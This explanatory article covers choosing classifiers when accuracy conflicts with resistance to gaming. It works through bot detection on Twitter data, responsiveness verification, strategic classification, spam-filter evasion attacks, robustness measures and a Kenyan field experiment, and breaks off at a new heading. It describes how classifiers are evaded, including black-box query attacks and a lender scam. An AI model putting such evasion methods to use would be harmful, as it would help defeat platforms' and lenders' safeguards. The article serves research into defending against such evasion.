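# Choosing a classifier when accuracy and resistance to gaming conflict

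## What is a gameable prediction, and why does it matter when choosing a classifier?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or legitimate mail, loan applicants into likely or unlikely to repay, and social media accounts into human or bot. Developers usually build one by machine learning, fitting the program to past cases whose correct category they already know. They usually produce several classifiers from the same data, sometimes hundreds, by varying the settings and inputs, and someone then has to choose which one to use.

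Choosing a classifier is harder when people have a stake in how they or their accounts are classified. Bot operators want their accounts to pass as human, and loan applicants want the loan. If they can work out which inputs matter, some of them will change those inputs. Gaming means changing one's inputs to get a more favorable prediction without changing the fact the classifier is meant to predict. A prediction is gameable if its subject could overturn it with changes the subject is able to make, and each study decides how easy those changes must be. The classifier that did best on past data may also have the most gameable predictions, in which case whoever chooses has to give up some accuracy for resistance to gaming, or some resistance for accuracy.

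### How a platform picks a bot detector

Suppose an online platform wants to detect bots, which are accounts run by software. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) works through this case with data on 3,431 Twitter accounts. Each account comes with the correct answer, human or bot, and 20 features. A feature is a recorded fact that the classifier takes as input, such as how many tweets the account has posted, how many replies it has posted, whether it is at least a year old, or whether it has at least 1,000 followers.

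The classifier turns the features into a score. Cheon and colleagues used regression models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Fitting a model means finding weights that separate the scores of bots from those of humans. We'll assume a high score means "probably a bot".

To turn scores into decisions, the platform sets a decision threshold and flags every account that scores above it. In an invented example, the platform checks 1,000 accounts, 100 of which are bots, and a threshold of 0.5 flags 70 bots and 20 humans. The 20 humans are false positives, and the recall, which is the share of bots caught, is 70%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might catch 85 bots but also flag 90 humans. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to flagged accounts, since deleting a real person's account is a much worse mistake than sending it to a reviewer.

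Because the threshold can move, people who compare classifiers often want a measure that does not depend on it. The usual one is the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that the classifier gives a random bot a higher score than a random human. If three bots score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two humans score 0.6 and 0.2, the bot has the higher score in five of the six bot–human pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

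Measuring the AUC on the same accounts used to fit the classifier would overstate its performance, because a flexible enough model can more or less memorise them. Developers therefore split the data. They fit every candidate on the training data, compare the candidates on validation data that played no part in the fitting, and then measure the winner again on test data. They need this last step because the winner of a large comparison probably did well partly by luck. Cheon and colleagues compared up to 901 candidates, and among that many, a few will happen to suit the particular accounts in the validation set. Validation and testing usually come before deployment, as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

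The obvious rule is to pick the candidate classifier with the highest validation score, and for many tasks that rule is right. If next month's accounts resemble the ones in the data, the candidate that best ranked the held-out accounts is the most likely to rank the new ones best too.

### What the validation score leaves out

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) pointed out that machine learning relies on new cases following the same distribution as the old ones, and that this can break down once people know something about the classifier and care about its output. In their school admissions example, a student's success correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' home, so in theory the number of books is a valuable feature. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who learn that the number counts can buy an attic full of them and leave them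 unread. The correlation in the old data was real, but it stops being useful once people act on it, which is roughly what economists call Goodhart's law.

A flagged bot can likewise post more tweets or alter its profile until its score drops below the threshold. In the example above, suppose the bot at 0.7 lowers its score to 0.45 by tweeting more. With a threshold of 0.5 it now passes as human, and because it also scores below the human at 0.6, the AUC drops from 5/6 to 4/6. The platform could not have seen this drop in its validation data, which was collected before the bot reacted. Those records measure clean performance, which is accuracy or AUC on data that nobody has altered in response to the classifier. Post-gaming accuracy, the accuracy after subjects have made the changes that serve them best, can be much lower, and two candidates with the same clean performance can differ widely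 in it.

The number of gameable flags depends on what an account can change. In Cheon and colleagues' model of the Twitter data, an account can add tweets, retweets and replies, but cannot change its follower milestones or the channel it posts from. Deciding what an account can change takes judgement, and a different list would make different predictions gameable. For example, Cheon and colleagues' introduction mentions reducing followers as one way for a bot to evade detection, but their model holds the follower milestones fixed.

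### Gaming, improvement and noise

Many changes that move a score are not gaming. Lending is a good example, because credit scores change for many reasons.

Some people in the United States pay a company to find an account holder who will add them to a credit account as an authorised user. According to the Federal Reserve Board, the person who pays receives neither the account number nor a card, so they cannot buy anything with the account. Its history may still raise their credit score in time for a loan application. This practice, called piggybacking, is a clear case of gaming because the applicant is no more likely to repay than before. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, reached a settlement that bars one group of sellers from marketing the service unless the buyer gets access to the account.

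Paying off old debt also raises the score. But in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) counts this as genuine improvement, because someone with less debt is more creditworthy. A lender has no reason to want a classifier that ignores the change.

Noise also differs from gaming, because the applicant isn't trying to change the score. Card balances go up and down from month to month, and Equifax's *Why Do Your Credit Scores Change?* explains that the score may move with them. Noise raises some applicants' scores and lowers others', and it is already in the lender's historical data, so the classifier's validation score reflects the errors it causes. Gaming pushes scores towards approval, and past data contain it only to the extent that applicants were gaming the lender's previous system.

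Gaming is hard to distinguish from improvement. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) formalize the distinction in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. They treat a subject's response as an intervention in a causal model that contains the features, the prediction and the true label. The response is gaming if it changes the prediction but not the true label, and improvement if it changes both for the better. Telling the two apart therefore requires knowing the causal relationships, which correlations in past data generally do not establish.

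Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. An applicant who piles up contributions to impress the classifier is gaming it if contributions only reflect skill, but becomes a better hire if contributing builds skill. They also show that a classifier can prompt improvement even when it uses only a feature that has no causal effect on the label. This happens when changing the feature together with its underlying cause takes the subject less effort than faking the feature alone.

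Bot detection mostly avoids this problem. An account run by software is still a bot however many tweets it sends, so almost any deliberate change that gets it past the detector is gaming. By the same definition, a person who is wrongly flagged and posts more to clear the flag is also gaming. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "bad" in this literature usually means bad for whoever operates the system. In lending, however, a count of the predictions that applicants could overturn would include those they could overturn by piggybacking and those they could overturn by repaying debt, so part of the total is desirable. Cheon and colleagues treat a loan denial that no possible action could reverse as a failure in itself.

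### What two research traditions assume about the subject

Research on strategic classification, which Hardt and colleagues founded, mostly concerns applicants such as students, borrowers and job seekers. The decision-maker publishes a classifier, and the subject then chooses the changes, if any, that give the greatest benefit after subtracting their cost. In Hardt and colleagues' version, acceptance is worth +1 to the subject and rejection −1, so a rejected subject gains 2 by becoming accepted and changes their inputs only if the cheapest way to do so costs less than 2. If it costs 3, they stay rejected even though they could get accepted. The decision-maker also knows these costs and can design the classifier around them.

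This setup assumes that both sides know a lot. Hardt and colleagues defend the published classifier by arguing that secrecy is unreliable because details leak, outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions, and regulation sometimes requires disclosure. Podimata, who surveyed the work that followed, found that most of it still assumes a fully informed subject who responds optimally. She calls full information a useful worst-case assumption but far from reality. Several researchers have modelled subjects who know only part of the rule, but no single model has become standard.

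The other tradition studies evasion attacks, and its typical subject is a spammer or a malware author. NIST traces early examples to work on spam filters in 2004. A spammer who writes "che@p" for "cheap" is carrying out an evasion attack, to take the example that Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, use. They describe the attacker as solving

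$$\min_{x'} \; c(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x') < 0,$$

where $x$ is the original message, $x'$ the altered one, $c$ the distance between them, and $g$ the classifier's score, which is negative for messages that it passes as legitimate. For a filter that only records which words a message contains, $c$ is simply the number of words that the spammer has to change. The formula has no term for what a successful evasion is worth. Cost ranks the possible evasions, and the attacker takes the cheapest, whereas Hardt and colleagues' applicant may decide that none of them is worth the trouble.

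Evasion researchers also vary what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Researchers study this case mainly to test a system against the worst adversary. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. Keeping a system's workings secret offers limited protection. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques can evade classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers may not need those techniques. When researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples, made with fairly simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

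These assumptions affect how gameable a classifier appears. Suppose a bot could escape detection by posting 5,000 more tweets. If posting takes almost no money or effort, as may well be true for software, the classifier is seriously vulnerable. If each tweet takes some money or effort, the operator may not bother. Instead of using a cost function, Cheon and colleagues specify which changes are feasible and estimate how often a random feasible change flips the prediction.

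### The choice between two candidates

In its simplest form, the platform's problem is a choice between two classifiers. In Cheon and colleagues' experiment, one has a test AUC of 0.763 and the other 0.727, so out of 100 random pairs of a bot and a human, the more accurate one ranks about 76 correctly and the other about 73. But 60.0% of the more accurate classifier's bot predictions are gameable, compared with 9.9% of the other's. A platform that looks only at validation scores will choose the more accurate classifier without learning this. Even a platform that knows both percentages has no set way to weigh three more correctly ranked pairs per hundred against fifty more gameable bot predictions per hundred. To do that, it would need to know how many bots will try to get past the detector and how far to trust the check behind the 9.9%.

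## How is the share of gameable predictions measured?

*Statistical Inference for Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the Twitter study, uses a definition and a statistical test to decide which predictions are gameable, which is how it produces figures like the 9.9% above. Other researchers measure how much a subject has to change, or check whether any change works at all. The choice of measure matters because two of them can rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders.

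### What a subject can change

An interaction model specifies which inputs can change, within what limits, and what else changes as a result. Its main part is the action set $A(x)$, which contains every deliberate change that a subject with current features $x$ can make.

Many of the limits apply to a single feature. In the Twitter model, an account's tweet count must be a whole number, can only go up, and cannot exceed 35,000. Replies are capped at 6,991 and retweets at 3,000. Other limits, called joint constraints, tie features together. For example, the data include both a tweet count and a yes/no feature for having no tweets, so an account that posts its first tweet has to change both. Account age is recorded as four yes/no features (at least 180, 365, 730 and 1,825 days). Only five of the sixteen combinations are possible, because an account that meets one age threshold also meets all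 the lower ones.

Some features change without the subject touching them. Cheon and colleagues call these changes downstream effects, and write the result of an action as

$$x' = x + a + r,$$

where $a$ is the deliberate change and $r$ the downstream effect. In their lending example, going from 12 monthly payments to 24 makes the applicant a year older. That effect is certain, but $r$ can also be random, as when a patient's bilirubin level differs from one lab test to the next. On Twitter, new tweets can bring new links with them. (The paper is inconsistent about how many: in one place each new tweet adds at most one link, in another at least one.)

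A reachable point is any $x'$ that a subject can arrive at in this way. The set of an account's reachable points is $R(x)$, and the rest of the measurement depends on getting this set right. A simpler rule, such as "no feature may move by more than 10%", would allow impossible changes, such as an account losing a follower milestone that it cannot lose, or having no tweets and 500 tweets at once.

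### Responsiveness, and how to estimate it

The responsiveness of a prediction is the probability that a feasible change, drawn at random, produces the target prediction:

$$\rho(x) = \Pr\left(f(x') \in \hat{Y} \mid x' \in R(x)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $\hat{Y}$ is the target, which for a flagged account is "human". If 4% of random feasible changes would get the account classified as human, $\rho$ is 0.04. In the Twitter experiment, the gameable share is the fraction of bot predictions with a responsiveness of at least 5%.

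One could also average the responsiveness of all the flagged accounts, which Cheon and colleagues mention as a way to describe a model, but the average loses information. If every change reverses 10 of 100 flags and no change reverses the other 90, the average is 10%. It is also 10% if each of the 100 flags is reversed by one change in ten. With a 5% threshold, the gameable share is 10% in the first case and 100% in the second.

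Most accounts have far too many reachable points to check them all, so Cheon and colleagues work from a random sample. For each account, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Group the features that constraints or downstream effects link. The tweet count, the "no tweets" feature and the link count form one group, and the reply count and the "no replies" feature form another.
2. Within each group, draw a change for every feature that the subject can alter, keeping to that feature's own limits. For a count that can only rise, this means picking a whole number at random between its current value and its cap.
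3. Check the combination against the joint constraints, and throw it away if it breaks one. The check is a small optimisation problem (a mixed-integer program), which a standard solver can handle.
4. Add the downstream effects, either by calculating them or by drawing them from their distribution.
5. Once there are $n$ points, run the classifier on each and count the ones that get the target prediction.

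The estimate $\hat\rho$ is that count divided by $n$. The grouping speeds up the procedure because a draw for tweets and a draw for replies can then succeed or fail separately. The procedure only requires querying the classifier, so it works for a regression model, a neural network or a vendor's product whose workings are secret.

Cheon and colleagues draw deliberate changes uniformly, so every feasible change is equally likely. They chose this to cover the whole range of possible changes, not to model how bot operators behave, and it has some odd consequences. For example, a typical draw for an account with no tweets adds about 17,500 tweets.

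### How many draws a verdict needs

Cheon and colleagues calculate that a platform needs at least 402 draws to estimate the responsiveness of one prediction with a 95% confidence interval no more than 10 percentage points wide. Halving the width takes 1,574 draws. But often the platform only needs to know whether responsiveness is below its threshold $\varepsilon$, and it can use a test for that.

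The test starts from the assumption that the prediction is gameable, $\rho \ge \varepsilon$, and gives up that assumption only on good evidence. From $n$ draws, it computes an upper confidence bound on $\rho$:

$$\rho^U = B_{1-\alpha}(n\hat\rho + 1,\; n - n\hat\rho),$$

where $B_{1-\alpha}(a, b)$ is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $1-\alpha$. The prediction passes, which means that the platform may treat it as not gameable, if $\rho^U < \varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a prediction that is in fact gameable passes at most 5% of the time.

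Even if every draw fails to change the prediction, a small sample cannot prove much. When responsiveness is exactly $\varepsilon$, the chance that all $n$ draws fail is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. That chance has to be below $\alpha$ before a run of failures counts as evidence, so

$$n > \frac{\log \alpha}{\log(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, this comes to 29 draws for a threshold of 10% and 59 for a threshold of 5%. In an example about predicting whether prisoners will be rearrested, Cheon and colleagues' first version used 20 draws with a 10% threshold and described this as enough. But even 20 failures out of 20 leave an upper bound of 13.9%, which is above the threshold.

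At the minimum sample size, one success is enough to fail a prediction, so many predictions fail even though their true responsiveness is below the threshold. With 59 draws, a prediction whose true responsiveness is 4% passes only about 9% of the time, and one at 1% passes about 55% of the time. If the platform counts every failed prediction as gameable, a small sample will therefore overstate the gameable share. More draws reduce the problem. Cheon and colleagues give the example of a hospital checking whether ordinary variation in measurements would trigger false sepsis alarms. With a threshold of 10%, a 1% risk of a wrong pass, and an 80% chance of passing a prediction whose true responsiveness is 5%, the hospital needs 254 draws. If 4 of them produce an alarm, the upper bound is about 4.5% and the prediction passes.

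Cheon and colleagues checked this method on the German credit data, a public set of 1,000 loan applicants. They chose it because each applicant's reachable set is small enough to list in full. Applicants can, for example, open a checking or savings account, find a guarantor or stay longer at the same address, and under the constraints they list, no applicant has more than 1,152 reachable points. This let them compute the true responsiveness and compare it with the sample estimate. With 30 draws per applicant and a 10% threshold, the estimate was off by 4.2 percentage points on average, and 97.9% of the predictions that the test labeled unresponsive really were. The revised version of the study reports an average error of 4.4%, with 88% of predictions below the threshold detected and 0.1% false alarms.

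For bot detection, the 0.1% is the more reassuring number, because a false alarm here is a gameable prediction that the test labels safe. It is far below the permitted 5% because that limit applies to predictions exactly at the threshold, and most gameable predictions are well above it. The check confirms that the sampling and statistics work when the interaction model is right, but it cannot confirm that German loan applicants or Twitter bots can make exactly the changes on the list.

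### Random changes and deliberate ones

A prediction with a responsiveness of 4% counts as safe under a 5% threshold. But someone who tries 50 random feasible changes, each from the same starting point, succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.96^{50}$, or about 87%.

On Twitter, a single account could not make all 50 attempts. Under the interaction model its tweet count only goes up, so once it has added 20,000 tweets it cannot go back and try 5,000. But an operator could make all 50 with fifty similar accounts, or by finding a way to query the classifier without posting. An operator who finds a change that works on one account can also try it on the rest.

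An operator who knows something about the classifier doesn't need to try changes at random. Suppose an account's bot score falls by one point for every 1,000 replies and rises by one point for every 1,000 tweets, and an account with neither has to lose three points to pass as human. (These weights are invented.) The operator posts 3,000 replies and no tweets, and the account passes. A random draw picks up to 7,000 replies and up to 35,000 tweets, which are roughly the caps in the Twitter model, so it usually adds more tweets than replies and raises the score. Only about 3.3% of draws succeed, which is below the threshold, so the prediction counts as safe.

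Suppose the account cannot tweet. A random draw then picks only the number of replies, and responsiveness, the share of draws that succeed, rises from 3.3% to 57%, even though the operator's best move hasn't changed. Cheon and colleagues warn that including too many possible changes can overestimate responsiveness. This example shows that it can also underestimate responsiveness, because the extra changes may be mostly useless and dilute the useful ones. So a platform cannot ensure a cautious estimate by giving accounts more freedom in the model than they have in reality.

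The share can be measured in the worst case, by counting a prediction as gameable if any feasible change overturns it. Allowing more changes can then never lower the share. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) developed an exact method for checking whether such a change exists, and Cheon and colleagues built on it. The method uses a solver to find the smallest feasible change, records the resulting point, excludes that change and repeats the search until no changes are left. It then runs the classifier on every recorded point. If any point gets the target prediction, the original prediction is gameable. If none does, the original prediction is not gameable, provided the list of points is complete. If the list is incomplete, the method abstains.

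Kothari and colleagues mainly had lending in mind, where the bad answer is "no", meaning that an applicant cannot change the prediction. In their small example, a lender uses two yes/no features, whether the applicant has applied before and whether they are at least 60, and both can only change from no to yes. The most accurate classifier rejects exactly the people for whom both are already yes. The data include 42 such people, 15 of whom would repay, and none of them can overturn the rejection. In bot detection, "yes" is the bad answer, and a single "yes" shows that a flag can be manipulated.

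They also name two ways a search can go wrong. A loophole is a supposed solution that breaks the constraints, so nobody could carry it out. A blindspot is a real solution that the search misses. Random sampling has blindspots by design, because a feasible change that works may exist even if every draw fails. A single successful draw does prove that one exists. The closest a sample can come to proving that none exists is to use a very low threshold, and Cheon and colleagues suggest 0.1% as an example. By the formula above, that takes 2,995 draws per prediction with no successes.

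Listing every point is exact but only practical for small sets. According to Cheon and colleagues, Kothari and colleagues' method is restricted to features with separate values, such as whole numbers, and to effects that are certain. An account with no tweets, retweets or replies can reach more than 700 billion combinations of those three counts within the Twitter model's caps. The regression models in the Twitter experiment compute the score as a weighted sum, so a solver can search directly for the reachable point with the lowest bot score. If the classifier still flags that point, no available change will avoid the flag. For a more complicated classifier, this search may be too large to run, and sampling is then the realistic option.

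### How far apart the two kinds of measure can be

Image classification researchers have compared random and worst-case measures for years. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) traces random measures to Webb and colleagues, who in 2018 proposed measuring a neural network's weakness by the probability that a random change to the input makes some wrong category score at least as high as the right one.

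 The definition in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) has the same form as responsiveness, with small alterations to an image in place of feasible actions.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers, random noise has to be larger than the smallest deliberate change to alter a prediction, by a factor that grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. The root is about 4.5 for 20 features and about 22 for a spam filter with 500 words, although the theorem's constants also affect the actual gap. Roughly, a deliberate change is concentrated in the one direction that matters, while noise is spread over $d$ directions and most of it cancels out. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary between categories does not curve too sharply. The exact factor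 does not carry over to the Twitter data, because tweets and replies don't behave like noise that can push in any direction, but the reason for the gap probably does.

Experiments suggest that robustness to random changes is easier to achieve than robustness to worst-case changes. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 image classifiers trained in 13 ways. Training on worst-case changes usually made a classifier more robust to both kinds of change. Methods aimed at random changes preserved more accuracy on unaltered images but left classifiers less robust to worst-case changes.

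The result also depends on how the random changes are drawn. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) defines robustness relative to a distribution of changes and proposes a cautious estimate for cases where that distribution is unknown. Bot detection is one of these cases, since nobody has a good record of what operators try after their accounts are flagged. Drawing uniformly is a convention, and if operators mostly make small changes or copy whatever worked for someone else, their success rate could be well above or below the responsiveness that Cheon and colleagues' procedure estimates.

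Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, considers worst-case measures particularly relevant when someone is acting maliciously, and random ones more practical when nobody is, as with a camera in bad weather. By that standard, a bot detector needs a worst-case measure. One argument for using a random measure anyway is that few operators know the classifier well enough to find the one change in a million that works, and a platform may be content to stop the rest. This seems reasonable up to a point. High responsiveness is good evidence that a prediction is gameable, because even clumsy attempts succeed, but low responsiveness is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

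### Counting the cost

A plain worst-case measure treats one extra tweet and 35,000 extra tweets alike, as long as both are feasible. To tell them apart, one needs a cost. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the attacker a budget $B$ and call an attack successful if

$$\max_{x' \in R(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \ne y] = 1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, x') \le B,$$

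where $y$ is the true category, $c$ is the cost of getting from $x$ to $x'$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The share evadable within the budget is the fraction of malicious cases for which such an $x'$ exists.

Image researchers usually limit the distance between $x$ and $x'$ instead, so that a person would not notice the change. Kireev and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for data in tables. If a fraudster switches from an Android phone to an iPhone, it is hard to say whether the change is noticeable, but it certainly costs money. Unlike distances, costs can also differ by direction. For example, gaining 1,000 followers is harder than losing them.

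The platform does not know the attacker's costs. Kireev and colleagues argue that it needs only a lower bound, since a classifier that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. They are right, but a very low bound brings back the original problem, because an attacker whose tweets are assumed to cost nothing can afford any feasible number of them.

Attackers also consider what they stand to gain, so a fraudster will spend more to get a \$2,000 payment through than a \$200 one. Kireev and colleagues therefore set the attacker's budget for each case to the gain minus the profit the attacker requires. The evadable share can also be weighted by the amount of money at stake. If a detector faces 90 fraudulent payments of \$200 and 10 of \$2,000, and only the large ones can evade it, the evadable share is 10% of the payments and 53% of the money.

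Another approach is to drop the budget and report how much evasion costs on average. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on spam and malware, use a measure called hardness of evasion:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[c(x^*, x)\right],$$

where $x^*$ is the cheapest version of the malicious case $x$ that escapes detection, and the average runs over all malicious cases. For their word-based spam filter, this is the average number of words that spammers have to change. Computing it means finding the cheapest evasion for every message. For nonlinear classifiers Zhang and colleagues' search may settle for an evasion that is only cheaper than its close neighbours, and the reported hardness is then too high.

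Weight evenness avoids the search altogether. It applies to linear classifiers and looks only at how evenly they spread their weight over the features. With the weights sorted by absolute size, $|w_{(1)}| \ge \dots \ge |w_{(d)}|$, the formula is

$$E = \frac{2}{d-1}\left[d - \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |w_{(i)}|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_{(j)}|}\right].$$

$E$ is 1 if all the weights are equal and 0 if one feature has all the weight. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give cumulative shares of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which add up to 3, so $E = \frac{2}{3}(4-3)$, or about 0.67. A higher $E$ is meant to indicate that an attacker has to alter more features, because no single one has much weight. But the formula doesn't account for which features the attacker can alter. A bot detector that relied entirely on the 1,000-follower milestone would score 0, the worst possible value, even though no account could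 game it under the Twitter interaction model.

Robust accuracy is the most common worst-case measure for image classifiers. It is the fraction of test cases that the classifier gets right whatever the allowed change:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{x' \in R(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i]$$

In practice, as Zhao describes, researchers run strong attacks on a test set and report the accuracy that remains, so an attack that misses a weakness makes the classifier look better than it is. Unlike post-gaming accuracy, robust accuracy assumes that every case changes in whatever way would fool the classifier, so it assumes that human accounts try to look like bots, which real people have no reason to do. With the same set of allowed changes, robust accuracy is therefore never higher than post-gaming accuracy, and it can be much lower. It also mixes the errors that a classifier makes anyway with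 the ones that gaming causes, whereas the gameable share of bot flags leaves out the bots that the classifier never caught.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose a mail provider is choosing between two spam filters. Filter A relies heavily on a few words. For 90% of spam, changing one word is enough to get past it, but the other 10% is so full of suspicious words that the spammer would have to change 100. Filter B gives weight to more words, and a spammer has to change 8 words in any message to get past it.

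| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Hardness of evasion | 10.9 words | 8 words |
| Spam that can evade by changing up to 5 words | 90% | 0% |
| Spam that can evade by changing up to 10 words | 90% | 100% |
| Spam that can evade by changing up to 100 words | 100% | 100% |

Filter A scores better than filter B on hardness of evasion, with an average of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10.9$ words changed. Yet a spammer who is willing to change 5 words gets past filter A 90% of the time and never gets past filter B. Filter A's average is high only because of the 10% of messages that need 100 changes, which were never going to get through. The median would have ranked the filters correctly here, at 1 word for filter A and 8 for filter B.

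The ranking also depends on the budget chosen, because it reverses again once spammers are willing to change 8 words or more. A provider that reports only the share evadable within 5 words in effect assumes that nobody will change 8. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the detection rate for a range of budgets, from 0 to 20 words in their spam experiments, with the filter set so that it wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail. They also repeat the test for a spammer who does not know the filter and trains an imitation of it on 500 emails. The smallest change that fools the imitation may well fail against the real filter, so they have this spammer use the whole budget to make the message look as legitimate as possible.

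On a graph like that, filter A's detection rate would drop to 10% at the first changed word and remain there, while filter B's would stay at 100% through seven changed words and fall to zero at the eighth. The provider would still have to judge how many words spammers will bother to change.

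## Why do accuracy and resistance to gaming pull apart?

When a developer fits a regression model, the weights depend on how well each feature correlated with the outcome in past data. Those data don't record how easily someone could change a feature. In Hardt and colleagues' school example, the number of books at home is a proxy, standing in for something the school can't observe directly, such as how much reading and encouragement a child gets. If books predict success as well as an entrance test does, the fitted model will give the two equal weight, however cheap the books are. Many useful features are proxies, and people can often change a proxy without changing what it stands in for.

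### A school with two features

Suppose the school uses only those two features and computes

$$\text{score} = \text{test} + w \times \text{books},$$

with both features measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average). Assume that students who go on to succeed average one standard deviation more on each feature than students who don't, and that within each group the two features are independent and follow a bell curve. The AUC is then

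$$\Phi\left(\frac{1+w}{\sqrt{2(1+w^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is highest at $w = 1$.

Now add prices. One standard deviation's worth of books costs \$200. Coaching in exam technique, which teaches the child nothing else, costs \$2,000 for one standard deviation on the test. A dollar spent on books therefore adds $w/200$ to the score and a dollar spent on coaching adds $1/2000$. Parents buy whichever adds more, so closing a gap of $g$ points costs them

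$$\frac{g}{\max(w/200,\; 1/2000)}.$$

The table shows what this comes to for a child whose score is one standard deviation below the cutoff. (The standard deviation of the score within each group is $\sqrt{1+w^2}$, so the gap in points grows a little with $w$.)

| Weight on books | AUC | Cheapest way to get admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.760 | \$2,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.781 | \$2,010 |
| 0.25 | 0.804 | \$825 |
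| 0.5 | 0.829 | \$447 |
| 1 | 0.841 | \$283 |

Accuracy and resistance to gaming start to conflict at a weight of 0.1, where a dollar spent on books begins to raise the score more than a dollar spent on anything else. Below 0.1, coaching is still the better purchase, so the school gains some accuracy from the books without making admission cheaper to buy. From 0.1 upwards, every increase in the weight improves the AUC but makes admission cheaper. The last increase, from 0.5 to 1, is the worst trade-off because it adds only 0.013 to the AUC and cuts the price of admission by more than a third.

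These AUCs all measure accuracy before gaming. Accuracy after gaming depends on which families buy the books. If every family bought the same number, all scores would rise equally and the ranking would stay the same, so the school could restore its original decisions by raising the cutoff. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) makes this point about linear rules when everyone is equally good at gaming, and adds that people may still waste a lot of effort. Accuracy falls when only some families know about the books and can afford them, because the number of books then partly measures that knowledge and money. In bot detection, the response is bound to be uneven because bot operators have far more reason than ordinary users to adjust their accounts.

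### When gaming does harm

A proxy that people can easily alter doesn't always lead to bad decisions. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg object to the claim, often made by government agencies and companies, that they must keep their algorithms secret to prevent gaming. They argue that whether disclosure leads to harmful gaming depends on how loosely the proxy is tied to what the decision should ideally rest on, how easily people can alter the proxy, and whether altering it leads to mistaken decisions.

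Cofone and Strandburg's example of a loose tie is an employer who wants to promote someone hardworking. An employee who says "I'll work very hard if you promote me" gives the employer almost no information, because anyone can say it. Working hard for a few weeks after the employer announces the promotion is better evidence, though an employee can still slack off afterwards. They explain that a signal is informative when it is easy to send for people who have the quality and hard for people who lack it. A high price alone therefore doesn't make a signal informative. In the school example, \$2,000 of coaching that works equally well for every child screens out families without \$2,000 but doesn't give the school the information it wanted.

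They point out that some features used to predict reoffending, such as a person's postal code or drug addiction, are extremely hard to change. But it's possible to misjudge how hard a feature is to change. The developers of the polygraph assumed that nobody could control their own blood pressure and perspiration, but people can learn to do so, reportedly without much effort.

The condition about mistaken decisions also matters for bot detection. When a wrongly flagged person games the classifier to clear the flag, they correct its mistake. Cofone and Strandburg count this as beneficial, along with changes that make the subject more deserving. In the earlier invented platform, 20 of the 90 flagged accounts belonged to humans, and the platform would be better off if those 20 flags were easy to overturn.

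Cofone and Strandburg conclude that claims about gaming are often exaggerated. Subjects don't choose what the algorithm predicts or how it combines features, and they can rarely break into the database, so they can usually change only their own behavior. To game the algorithm effectively that way, they need to know which features count and roughly how much. A machine-learned rule may combine hundreds of features in complicated ways, and even someone who understood it might have to change many of them in a coordinated way. Making all those changes together may be hard even if some of the features are easy to change individually.

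This argument is convincing for a prisoner seeking parole, but less so for a bot operator. A linear rule usually doesn't require coordination. In the school example, parents can ignore the test and keep buying books. People who game classifiers professionally can also experiment. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), the later version of Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's study, cites a Bloomberg report about a lender that based its decisions on phone data. A scammer spent several months generating data with 30 SIM cards, worked out the lender's approval patterns, took \$30,000 in one day and vanished. Secrecy and complexity probably do make gaming harder, but someone has to measure how much harder.

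### A field experiment in Kenya

As far as Björkegren and colleagues know, theirs is the first study to estimate how hard gaming is for people, build a rule around the estimates, and then test the rule on people with a reason to game it.

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi, and recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Each participant installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, including calls, texts, apps and battery. The app imitated digital credit services, which use such data to decide whom to lend to. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid participants according to what it predicted about them, such as their income or whether they scored above the median on an intelligence test. Making more phone calls for a week does not raise anyone's income or intelligence,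 so changes people made for the money were gaming.

#### Estimating the costs

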